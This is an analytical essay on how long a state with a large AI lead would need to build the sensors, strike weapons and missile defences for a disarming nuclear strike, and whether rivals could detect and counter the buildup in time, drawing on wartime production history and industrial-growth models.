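# How long an AI-driven buildup toward a disarming nuclear strike would take, and whether rivals would see it coming

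## What a disarming attack requires and why the time to build it matters

Nuclear deterrence works when a state holds back from attacking a nuclear-armed rival because it expects ruinous retaliation. That threat depends on the rival's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after absorbing an attack. To escape the threat, a state would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. Strategists call it counterforce when a state targets an opponent's weapons, above all its nuclear forces, instead of its cities. A disarming capability is an extreme form of counterforce, the ability to destroy or intercept so much of a rival's arsenal that the attacker could tolerate the retaliation.

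Military planners have studied disarming attacks for decades, but no state has had the means to carry one out against a large modern arsenal. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Govind Pimpale (2026) argues that AI could provide the means by making military hardware far cheaper to design and produce for whichever state leads in AI. The common reply is that the hardware would still take years to build, that the rival would see it being built, and that the rival would use those years to protect itself. Judging whether the rival would have enough time requires knowing what the attacker would have to overcome.

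### Silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers

Nuclear weapons survive an attack because they are hard to destroy or hard to find. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Lieber and Press argue that technology is eroding both protections. According to the abstract of a talk with the same title, the causes are leaps in weapon accuracy and a revolution in remote sensing.

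A silo is a reinforced underground shaft that holds a missile, and its location is known. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts about 350 new Chinese silos, most of them about three kilometres apart in three desert fields. Silos are strong enough that an attacker needs nearly a direct hit on each one, ideally with a nuclear weapon. That protection has weakened over the years. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes a secret 1983 US study indicating that, on generous assumptions, the new and very accurate MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

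A mobile launcher is a truck that carries and fires a ballistic missile. Russia and China have them, but the United States, Britain and France do not. The trucks are fragile, so their crews hide them under netting, under bridges and in tunnels, and move them in short drives at night or beneath heavy cloud. In a March 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said that an attacker would have to find every launcher deep inside enemy territory and destroy them all more or less at once, while also attacking everything else.

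Ballistic missile submarines carry long-range nuclear missiles and survive by staying hidden at sea, for months if necessary. Seawater is almost opaque to radar, so searchers must listen for submarines, but the oceans are noisy and modern submarines are extremely quiet. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that submarines sometimes collide underwater because they cannot detect each other.

Bombers survive by taking off, and unlike missiles, they can turn back. On the ground, they are the easiest target in the arsenal. Russia has roughly 60, which do not normally carry nuclear weapons, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed seven Russian bombers at two air bases.

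An attacker has to defeat all of these at the same time, with almost no room for error. Russia has 13 missile submarines, of which about two are usually in maintenance. Each carries 16 missiles with four to six warheads apiece, or 64 to 96 warheads in total. If an attacker had a 95% chance of finding and sinking each of the other 11, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of sinking them all would be 0.95 to the power of 11, or about 57%. At 99% per submarine, it would be about 90%, leaving a 10% chance that at least one submarine survives to launch dozens of warheads. Independence is a simplification, because one wrong assumption about the sensors could let several submarines escape together. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads across its whole force, so an attack that destroyed 99% of them would leave about 18.

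Strategists have long disagreed about how much retaliation an attacker could tolerate. The dominant view among academics, as Winter-Levy summarised it for 80,000 Hours, is that destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves very little, because the other 10% would still devastate the attacker. Optimists in this debate go further. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes them as believing that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because even a small chance of retaliation weighs heavily on an attacker. The opposing school, whose approach has long been US government policy, is called damage limitation. Its adherents see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. This disagreement affects how long a buildup would take, because an attacker who will accept the loss of two cities needs less hardware than one who will accept none, and can finish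 sooner.

### Peacetime arsenals and alerted ones

Most of the time, a good part of every arsenal is parked, with mobile launchers in garrisons, bombers on airfields, and some submarines in port. Among the three largest nuclear powers, China goes furthest, storing nearly all of its roughly 620 warheads apart from the missiles. Kristensen (2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that only about 34 were on missiles in January 2026. Russia keeps its silo and submarine missiles ready to fire within minutes. Worldwide, between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high operational alert at the start of 2026, nearly all of them Russian or American. The figure is from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, as reported in Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*.

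In a crisis, launchers leave their garrisons, more submarines put to sea, and crews arm the bombers. China would mount warheads on its missiles as it moved through what analysts describe as a six-stage sequence from everyday readiness to a formal launch order.

The capabilities an attacker needs depend heavily on whether it plans to strike the peacetime arsenal or the alerted one. For the peacetime arsenal, Pimpale reduces the problem to two hard tasks, which are to locate the handful of submarines at sea and to strike all the fixed sites before anyone can fire back. Satellites that track truck-mounted launchers hardly matter in that case, because the launchers are at their bases, but they matter a great deal against an alerted arsenal. China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26 alone, an intermediate-range missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Probably only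 a minority of these launchers have a nuclear mission, but an attacker that could not tell which ones would have to track them all.

Pimpale therefore regards a strike out of the blue as the most technically feasible version. Kristensen and colleagues think an attack on China is unlikely to come that way. They expect a period of rising tension first, long enough for China to load its warheads onto its missiles, and they judge it impossible even for a large nuclear power to catch every launcher hidden in tunnels across China's mountains. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Pimpale is describing the most feasible attack rather than the most likely one. Targeting the peacetime arsenal requires a smaller and quicker buildup, but a rival that notices the buildup can raise its alert level and keep it raised, leaving the attacker with a force designed for peacetime targets.

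### What the attacker would have to build

A disarming attack first requires wide-area sensors. On land, that means enough radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, to watch the same roads almost continuously. Nobody is sure what would work at sea. Pimpale suggests that radar satellites could detect the faint surface wake of a moving submarine in some conditions, and that satellites carrying lasers could detect even a stationary one in clear weather. The alternative is to put sensors in the water, perhaps millions of them. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that universal coverage would put some of them in contested waters, where a rival could sabotage them.

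A submarine soon moves away from where a satellite spotted it, so the attacker also needs uncrewed underwater vehicles to find each submarine and follow it. Most of today's vehicles have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them.

The attacker also needs strike weapons fast and accurate enough to hit every silo, garrison, port and airfield, plus whatever the sensors have found in the open. How many it needs depends on how good the sensors are. Most unclassified models assume that an attacker who knows only roughly where a launcher is will bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads, so better tracking reduces the number of warheads required. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* applies the same reasoning to submarines and concludes that China would be the most constrained,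 because it has only about 600 warheads to use against large areas of ocean.

Some missiles will still get through, and missile defence has to intercept them. Pimpale considers this the part that makes the scheme viable, and it is also where present forces fall furthest short. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each about 55% accurate. Pimpale's hypothetical attacker has thousands of interceptors on the ground and around 100,000 in orbit.

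### The argument from time and visibility

The size of that list is the main reason for thinking deterrence would outlast even a large lead in AI. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A disarming capability needs new hardware at very large scale.
2. The hardware takes years to build and deploy.
3. Rivals see it.
4. Rivals recognise what it is for.
5. Rivals can put an answer in place before it is finished.

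If all five hold, by the time the attacker finishes its buildup it will face a different arsenal from the one it set out to destroy.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani rely on most of these premises in the 80,000 Hours interview. They argue that filling the ocean with sensors and building vast missile defences would visibly change the physical world, and that rivals would have time to respond. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects that AI progress spread over months to years would probably be slow enough for a rival to notice and react. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein supply the fifth premise in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), where they argue that states that saw a threat to their arsenals would work to harden them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes the argument most concretely. The Trump administration's own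 generous estimate for building Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, is three years, which is long enough for a rival to add warheads or sabotage the unfinished system.

The same essay limits the argument to states with their own AI industry. China could probably keep up. Russia, according to the essay, could do little with the time its arsenal would give it.

Pimpale makes the most thorough case for doubt. He estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead could break out in two to five years, improving its weapons faster than the defender could improve its countermeasures. Goldstein and Salib report the view of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI, who describes an attack with almost no slow buildup. In his scenario, superintelligent systems would find the defender's nuclear weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

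Much of Pimpale's case against the fifth premise rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by the other. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side adding missiles easily wins the spending race. The race would reverse if the interceptor cost $100,000, but that would take a hundredfold cut. Pimpale forecasts that AI could reduce the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. The side adding missiles would then be worse off, but its position would be far from hopeless.

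Supporters of the argument also concede weak points. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI might let a state learn much more from the intelligence it already collects. Rivals would then have little new hardware to see, and the first and third premises would fail. Delaney worries about the fourth premise because spies can report accurately what a rival is developing while their government misjudges what it will lead to.

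### Build time and reaction time

Whether deterrence survives a buildup depends on two durations. Build time runs from the decision to build a disarming capability until it works at the needed scale. Reaction time is how long a rival takes to detect the buildup, interpret it, choose a response and carry it out. If both are measured from the attacker's decision, the conclusion that deterrence survives holds only when reaction time is shorter than build time. When reaction time is longer, the difference is a window of vulnerability, during which the attacker's disarming capability works but the rival's response is not yet in place. For example, a four-year reaction to a three-year buildup would leave a one-year window.

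AI would speed up some parts of a buildup, and of a rival's response, more than others. It might shorten design and production drastically, but build time also includes testing, new doctrine and training forces to get thousands of steps right on the first attempt. Winter-Levy expects those to lag well behind the technology. Some of the rival's countermeasures are cheap and crude. Netting over roads, decoy trucks and faster launchers do not require AI as good as the attacker's. Other countermeasures take as long as anything the attacker has to build. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment.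 The factor of ten is an assumption rather than a forecast, but the thought experiment shows how badly a rival could fare if its only answer were a new submarine.

The two durations also affect each other, because every decoy or extra launcher the rival fields during the buildup raises the scale the attacker needs and so lengthens the build time. The rival can benefit before its response is complete if the attacker comes to doubt enough that a strike would succeed. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is also less likely to strike pre-emptively if it thinks it still has time to respond. They say the slow, expensive, human-paced science of the past provided "a measure of transparency useful for stability", and they leave open how much of that transparency will remain as AI speeds up research.

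States sometimes react too slowly. From roughly the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter and to change how it used them. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the US advantage never amounted to a disarming capability, but it lasted for years against a superpower that had strong reason to end it.

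## How fast states have raised arms production in wartime

Past arms surges are the best evidence of how quickly a state can build weapons when it puts nearly everything else aside. The largest was in American aircraft production during the Second World War. Measured by weight, which accounts for a heavy bomber taking far more work to build than a trainer, US output rose about 64-fold between 1939 and 1944. That is six doublings in five years, or about one every ten months.

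Aircraft output grew much more slowly in Germany and Japan. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, shows that the number of planes built per year, rather than their weight, rose about fivefold in Germany and sixfold in Japan over the same five years, doubling roughly every two years. The United States started lower, with 2,141 military planes in 1939 against Germany's 8,295, and nobody was bombing its factories.

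The ten-month average also hides a slowdown. The same chapter gives the weight of airframes, meaning aircraft without their engines, for each year from 1940:

| Year | Airframe weight (million pounds) | Growth over previous year | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 24.6 | – | – |
| 1941 | 90.5 | 3.7-fold | 6 months |
| 1942 | 314.8 | 3.5-fold | 7 months |
| 1943 | 758.8 | 2.4-fold | 9 months |
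| 1944 | 1,101.1 | 1.5-fold | 22 months |

Aircraft output grew fastest while it was still tiny. Growth slowed in 1944 partly because the military needed fewer planes and began cutting its requirements after March. The effect of a low starting point is even clearer for tanks. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, counts 309 American tanks built in 1940 and 29,500 in 1943. Output doubled every five and a half months on average, mostly because the country was making so few tanks in 1940.

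### What had to come before the planes

American aircraft production rose sharply in 1942, but the groundwork had begun four years earlier with foreign money. In 1938 Britain ordered up to 250 bombers from Lockheed for $25 million, when the company's annual revenue was $2–3 million. By 1940 Britain and France had ordered more than 6,000 American planes and put $72 million into American aircraft factories. By one estimate, these orders and investments brought the expansion forward by a year.

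In May 1940, as Germany overran western Europe, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year. A hundred days later the military had ordered 343. Congress was still debating the profit limits and tax rules that made companies reluctant to build new plants. The government eventually paid for most of the factories itself, and by the end of the war it owned about 90% of the country's aircraft manufacturing capacity.

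Construction crews could put up a factory building in as little as 30 days. Equipping it with machine tools, which cut and shape metal, took much longer. The Martin company's plant in Omaha was supposed to have all its tools by 1 January 1942 but had only half by then. Almost every major manufacturer blamed a shortage of machine tools for its delays at some point between 1940 and 1943.

Manufacturers also lacked usable drawings. Before the war, skilled mechanics built planes more or less by hand, and foremen kept many of the details in their heads. When Ford took on the B-24 bomber, it found drawings for only about 80% of the aircraft, and its engineers had to turn the original 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000. Ford's Willow Run plant produced almost nothing for two years. In 1944 it produced more than half as much airframe weight as all of Germany, but by then the army wanted the larger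 B-29.

Design changes also complicated production. Manufacturers pressed the government to freeze its designs, and the Army Air Forces tried, but combat kept exposing faults, and crews in the desert and the Arctic needed different equipment. The compromise was to keep assembly lines building a standard model and fly the finished planes to separate modification centres for rework. These centres absorbed between a quarter and a half of all the labour that went into American military aircraft.

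A disarming force would need sensors and weapons that nobody makes yet, so the time from starting a design to producing it in quantity may matter more than the doubling time. The official history gives dates for the start of design and the 500th delivery of twelve combat aircraft. Leaving out the B-17, whose long delay had little to do with engineering, the six designs begun before 1939 took about four and a quarter years on average, and the five begun later took about three. The P-51 fighter took two years and the B-29 took four. The emergency therefore saved roughly 15 months per design, but the work still took years.

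### From machine tools to aluminium to people

By the end of 1942 the aircraft factories mostly had the tools they needed, but now they were short of aluminium. Early forecasts of demand had been far too low, each new presidential target widened the gap, and some companies hoarded metal that others needed. In March 1943 the chairman of the Aircraft Production Board blamed production delays on bad management, while the Army Air Forces blamed the shortage of materials. A national system for rationing steel, copper and aluminium, and better ways of working the metal, had largely ended the shortage by that summer.

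Labour became the next worry. The aircraft workforce, including suppliers, grew from perhaps 100,000 in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million in December 1943. The official historians doubt that the industry ever ran short of workers overall, but it did run short of skilled workers, engineers and managers. The average workforce of the five leading airframe companies grew from 3,500 at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 five years later, and few executives knew how to run a company that size.

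The historians' own rough figures suggest that hiring contributed more to the growth than new production methods did, although they give new methods more credit than any other factor. Between 1940 and 1944, output by weight rose 45-fold and the workforce about 16-fold, so output per worker rose a little less than threefold. Output therefore doubled about five and a half times, with extra workers accounting for four of those doublings and higher output per worker for the rest. The two are hard to separate completely, because the industry could not have used so many untrained people without assembly lines, which broke the work into steps that newcomers could learn quickly.

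### Whether pressure made factories more productive

In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) tested whether factories already at full capacity could respond to more orders, using monthly reports that every manufacturer in the wartime aircraft industry had to file with the Army Air Forces. The reports cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, and record the hours of work per finished plane, the floor space in use and the shifts worked.

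The government sent orders to the plants it expected to do well, so comparing busy plants with quiet ones would mislead. Ilzetzki therefore looked for changes in demand that came from the war itself. Commanders wanted more bombers at one stage and more transports at another, for reasons unrelated to any particular factory. To predict demand for each production line, Ilzetzki used all other plants' output of the same broad type of aircraft.

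On average, a 1% increase in demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year, after allowing for extra floor space and longer running hours. For each extra 1% of demand, output per hour rose about 60% more at the plants that had been using their capacity hardest at the start of the war than at plants with slack, and a productivity measure that also counts capital rose about twice as much. The busier plants adopted assembly lines, passed work to subcontractors and kept absenteeism down. Overall, however, the plants that had started with more slack improved slightly more between 1943 and 1945, though the difference was not statistically significant.

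So a factory already running at full capacity can still raise its output. But if higher productivity accounts for a third of each increase, the other two thirds must come from more workers, machines and floor space, which take time to add. Ilzetzki found that spending on new buildings produced usable floor space about nine months later.

But across U.S. manufacturing as a whole, output relative to labour and capital fell by an estimated 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944 (Field 2023, *The Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948*). This is consistent with falling costs for individual weapons. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, imagines an economy that makes only heavy bombers. It stops building B-24s, retools and starts on B-29s at a much higher cost per plane. Costs fall steadily for whichever bomber is in production,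 yet the economy may be no more efficient at the end than at the beginning.

Field's numbers are open to argument because they depend on how many B-24s a B-29 was worth, and there was no market price to settle that. It is harder to dispute that factories lose some of what they have learned when they change products. That would be a problem for a state attempting a disarming buildup, because it would have to keep changing what it produced if its rival kept changing its defences.

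### Missiles and drones since 2022

The current American missile expansion is much slower than the aircraft programme. In January 2026, the Pentagon agreed with Lockheed Martin to expand production of two important interceptors, shortly before a war with Iran used up more than half of the US stock of both. Production of the PAC-3, fired by the Patriot system, is to rise from about 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030. Production of THAAD, which intercepts missiles at higher altitudes, is to rise from 96 a year to 400. *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, a study by the think tank CSIS, gives both targets. Neither interceptor is designed to stop the intercontinental missiles that a disarming attacker would worry about most, but no other weapon now in mass production comes closer to doing so.

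The plan would double PAC-3 production every 28 to 35 months, depending on when in 2030 the line reaches full speed. The THAAD figures are less clear. *Arsenal of Procrastination* (Ruhe and Cicurel, 2026) puts the existing line's normal rate at 48 interceptors a year and its maximum, with several shifts, at 96. The United States had received no THAAD interceptors since 2023.

Part of the delay is the time it takes to make each missile. CSIS reports that advanced munitions of this kind have lead times, from order to delivery, of 25 to 51 months. *Scaling Patriot Production*, from the think tank FPRI, puts the lead time at 24 months for the PAC-3 missile and 30 months for its solid rocket motor, partly because the motors take a long time to cure. On that schedule, interceptors that the Pentagon paid for in April 2026 will probably not arrive before mid-2028.

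The number of PAC-3s Lockheed can finish depends largely on the supply of radar seekers and rocket motors. Boeing makes all the seekers, which guide the missile to its target, at one site in Alabama. It delivered around 650 to 700 in 2025, hardly more than the 620 missiles Lockheed delivered. Aerojet Rocketdyne makes the rocket motors, and also makes motors for THAAD interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. A second supplier would help, but Ruhe and Cicurel note that testing and certifying its parts can take years.

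Some of the slowness is political. The Pentagon bought only 341 PAC-3s in the 2026 budget year, though the existing line could have made about 650 with one shift a day. It asked for 3,203 for 2027, but 92% of them depended on a separate budget bill that might not pass. The manufacturer is also still adding factory space. *Lockheed invests $300M in Texas plant to feed missile surge* (Scanlon, 2026) reported one such expansion in October. A government set on building a disarming force could remove the budget delays, as Roosevelt's eventually did, but it would still have to wait for the propellant to cure and the tests to finish.

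Simpler weapons can be delivered sooner. The Pentagon signed an agreement for low-cost cruise missiles in May 2026 and expects the first 1,000 of one model in 2027, whereas a Tomahawk takes 34 months from contract to first delivery. Ukraine's drone industry, the best-known wartime example, has gone from a small base to mass production since 2022, largely by assembling small drones from commercial motors, batteries and electronics that foreign factories, many of them in China, already made in bulk. Because Ukraine did not have to create the industries that make those parts, its success gives little guidance on how fast a country could multiply its output of radar satellites or of interceptors able to hit a warhead in space.

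### Whether wartime surges are an upper bound

A ten-month doubling time is not necessarily the limit, even though it was the best the world's richest industrial power could do in a world war. The American surge depended on taking resources from the rest of the economy, which cannot continue for long.

Gropman rejects the idea of a US production miracle, and the national figures support this view. War spending rose from under 2% of US output in 1939 to 40% in 1944, while the economy grew by about half. War output therefore rose at least 30-fold (at least 20 times the share of an economy 1.5 times as large), or nearly five doublings. Economic growth accounted for only 0.6 of a doubling, and the switch from civilian to military production accounted for the rest. Even the economic growth relied on idle workers, as unemployment fell from 8.1 million in 1940 to under 0.7 million in 1944.

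From a 40% share, arms production could double only another 1.3 times, even if the economy produced nothing else. After that, it could grow no faster than the economy, which would have taken more than eight years to double at its wartime rate. The aircraft figures are therefore a poor guide to how fast a whole economy could expand, but a much better one to how fast a single programme within it could. By Ilzetzki's figures, aircraft procurement peaked at about a tenth of prewar GDP, and a state could in principle devote that much to a disarming programme without AI speeding up its economic growth.

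Its civilian factories would have to be suitable, though. When Ford began making aircraft engines, its existing equipment could supply only a tenth of the tooling it needed. The Pentagon has again been asking carmakers to consider making weapons, according to FPRI. Missile seekers probably differ more from cars than aircraft engines did.

The wartime factories also depended on human labour, which suggests that an AI-driven buildup could be faster. In 1942 aircraft manufacturers had to hire 2,100 people to add 1,000 to the workforce, because so many left. The new workers also needed training and managers to organise them. Using robots would avoid staff turnover, and AI might do much of the engineering and management, although the robots would still have to be built.

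The complexity of modern weapons, however, would slow production. A modern interceptor depends on specialised parts that only one or two suppliers can make, and it has to work the first time. Engineers in the Second World War rushed the B-29 into service and fixed many of its faults after it had gone to war, but an attacker planning to destroy a nuclear arsenal in one strike would not have that chance.

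It is unclear how these two effects balance out, so ten months is a useful benchmark but not a strict upper bound. A production line that started at 600 interceptors a year, about the current PAC-3 rate, and doubled its output every ten months would need about six years to make the 100,000 orbital interceptors in Pimpale's scenario. At the pace of the PAC-3 expansion, it would need about 13 years. Both figures assume a working production line at the start, which a new wartime aircraft design took about three years to reach. To finish in five years, the line would have to double its output every eight months. To finish in two years, the low end of Pimpale's estimate for the whole breakout, it would have to keep doubling its output in less than three months. Even in the aircraft programme's fastest year, output took about six months to double.

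## How far AI and robots could shorten production

An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once AI-run machines can build more such machines without human labour. Several published estimates put this growth at roughly one doubling a year. It would loosen most of the limits that held back wartime aircraft production. A smaller change could come sooner if AI took over the office work of engineering, which could make weapons cheaper and quicker to produce even if factories stayed much as they are.

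### Better-directed workers, then robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, sketches how AI might begin to speed up production. People would still do the physical work, but AI would direct them. It would watch through phone cameras and sensors, correct mistakes, and plan the flow of work through whole factories.

The note estimates a roughly tenfold gain in output by multiplying three guesses. Constant advice from AI would make average manual workers as good as the best ones, roughly doubling output. Better management would raise average firms to the level of top firms, about tripling it. Office workers replaced by AI would take up manual work, doubling it again. The product is 12, which the note rounds down to ten.

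The factor of three looks the weakest. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses a much smaller figure in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of online essays. In US government statistics, a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces roughly 50% more per unit of input than the average plant. Only about a third of the spread comes from things AI could supply, such as good management and education. By those numbers, better management would add about 12%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Forethought, because the top firms it considers may be above the 90th percentile, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

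A tenfold rise in output would also need about ten times as much steel and much more electricity, which advice and extra labor would not supply. Output per worker in the wartime aircraft industry rose a little less than threefold in four years. Tenfold is better read as an optimistic estimate for factories with idle machines and plentiful materials than as a forecast for a whole arms industry.

Robots would then replace the human workers, and growth would depend on how quickly the robots could multiply. The number of robots in the world last doubled over six years. Forethought estimates that doubling would take about one year if AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

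One of the two calculations behind that estimate divides manufacturers' physical capital by their annual value added, which is sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services. In 2022 American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value added. (The note prints both figures as billions.) If all that value added could take the form of new factories and machines, manufacturers would need about 2.1 years (5.4 ÷ 2.6) to produce as much capital as they already had.

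That figure leaves out compounding. If new machines went to work immediately, capital would grow at 2.6 ÷ 5.4, or 48% a year, and would double in ln 2 ÷ 0.48, or about 1.4 years. If a tenth of the stock wore out and had to be replaced each year, growth would fall to 38% and the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years. Forethought reaches a doubling time of a year or less by assuming that AI management would make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which is again the doubtful step.

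The other calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the pace of a very good worker might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But a robot's price today covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the factory lasts for years. Doubling the robot population every few months would require building new factories just as fast. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to between one and two years, then lowers it to about one because AI would replace the human office work included in the robot's price. It gives this method less weight, and its appendix gives a looser doubling time, "on the order of a few years".

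Growth might speed up later. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the number initially doubled once a year and the growth rate doubled after three doublings, the faster pace would arrive after two or three years, in time to affect the second half of a five-year buildup.

### What input-output tables add

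Factories cannot double by themselves, because they depend on mines, steelworks and power stations that have capital of their own. Damon Binder's calculation covers the whole supply chain by using input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. They show, for example, how much aluminium goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft and how much electricity goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables record the buildings and machines each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

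The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. For example, in an economy that makes only general-purpose machines, 100 machines might make 100 more each year, with 40 of those going into parts and replacements. The other 60 join the stock, so the economy can grow by at most 60% a year.

With hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping becomes

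x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry, A gives the inputs that production uses up, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment each industry needs per unit of yearly output. Consumption is zero, so everything left over goes into growth. The von Neumann rate is the growth rate g at which some mix of industries can all grow at the same pace while using all of their output. At that rate, output doubles every ln 2 ÷ g years.

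*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this to US tables from 2017, keeping that year's production methods and replacing only the workers. The growth rates in the essay imply these doubling times, with each row adding a further cost to the row above:

| Costs included | Current operating hours | Plants staffed around the clock | Machines never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
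| Robots and computers cost money | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and energy become dearer | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| New equipment and buildings take time | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

The cost of robots has surprisingly little effect on how fast the economy could grow. Even if robots and the computing behind them cost ten times the central estimate, the economy would still double in just over two years at current operating hours. Consumption slows growth the most. Energy also has an effect, as running everything on solar power with batteries, or on nuclear power, would lengthen the doubling time to about a year and a half.

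A later essay in the series argues that production could take four to eight months. Automated factories would need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs, and could use cheap buildings and machines meant to last only a few years. They could also return to some methods from 1947, which used more labour and less equipment. The case for dropping offices is strong, but the allowance for cheaper machines is much weaker because its upper limits are an AI model's engineering estimates, unsupported by measurements.

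One doubling a year is slightly slower than the growth of American aircraft production during the Second World War, but it could last much longer because the economy itself would keep doubling.

A state would still have to choose between expanding its industry and building weapons. Weapons count as consumption because an interceptor cannot make another interceptor. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months instead of every year. Over a long enough period, the quickest way to build a large stock of almost anything is to make machines that make more machines, then switch to the final product near the end.

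The single-product economy shows how much the order matters. Suppose it could double every year and had five years to make as many weapons as possible. The best plan would be to put all output into growth for about three and a half years, then all of it into weapons. This would yield around 2.5 times as many weapons as splitting output evenly between the two throughout. Real factories cannot switch overnight, as the example assumes, so a real programme would have to start switching earlier and would gain less. Either way, the attacker's weapons would arrive late in the buildup, with little time left to test them or train with them.

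### Several years to get going

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for such growth. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output and would have to reach 17%. *The AI Industrial Explosion* traces this shift industry by industry, holding people's consumption at its present level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity is the slowest essential industry to double, taking 4.3 years with current operating hours or 2.4 years with round-the-clock work. Realistic construction delays lengthen the 2.4 years to about four. The next doubling takes about two more years. Binder expects total production to need several years to double for the first time.

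Forethought counted fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots ever made as of 2025. In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year, which would require it to double about every six months from that base. Binder compares this with work by the research group Epoch AI, which found that producing 5–15 million humanoids a year by 2030 was plausible if demand surged. Epoch AI also found doubling times of 10–16 months for established types of robot. The model's early growth therefore looks optimistic, though car factories and their suppliers already make many of the parts.

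The slow start also reduces the advantage a lead gives early in the buildup. Binder notes that if production doubles every year, a two-year head start gives four times the production. This holds for two states of equal size once both are growing at full speed. But in one of Binder's middle cases, where half of output is invested and new capital takes half a year to come into use, electricity supply doubles after 4.3 years and quadruples after 6.6. When the leader's supply had quadrupled, a rival two years behind would be at 4.6 years and would already have more than doubled its own, so the leader would have less than twice as much.

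All these timetables begin when AI can do every job in production, including the manual ones. Binder argues that once AI could do everything a remote worker does, it would soon be able to do manual work too, because remote work already includes spatial reasoning and real-time control. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so robots have lacked a competent controller rather than the hardware.

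*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) presents the opposing case. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as handling objects. In the paper's numerical example, cognitive work becomes fully automated after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The gap is 80 years because the example assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much computation per hour and that available computation grows by only about 20% a year. Forethought's figures for cheaper chips and better algorithms imply at least one and a half doublings a year, which would shorten the gap to about 15 years. The example also assumes that the physical task needs roughly 280 times the computing power that Binder allows for an entire human brain. A gap of 80 years is therefore hard to believe, but it is quite possible that a state would have AI engineers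 and accountants several years before it had AI welders.

### How much office work is there to save?

The tenfold cut in hardware costs that Pimpale forecasts could come in that period, by the mid-2030s. It requires AI that can handle design, test analysis and paperwork, but no progress in robotics.

Much of the evidence comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28–48% of their spending, and finance, legal work, compliance and sales make up 21–22%. The other 31–51% is the direct cost of what they sell, including welding, assembly, purchased parts and the salaries of production engineers.

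If AI made the first two categories free, costs would fall to between 31% and 51% of their present level, a two- to threefold saving. The saving would be smaller in practice, because research budgets also pay for propellant, test stands and hardware. To reach a tenfold saving, the companies would also have to cut their direct costs, by two-thirds at the 31% figure and by four-fifths at the 51% figure.

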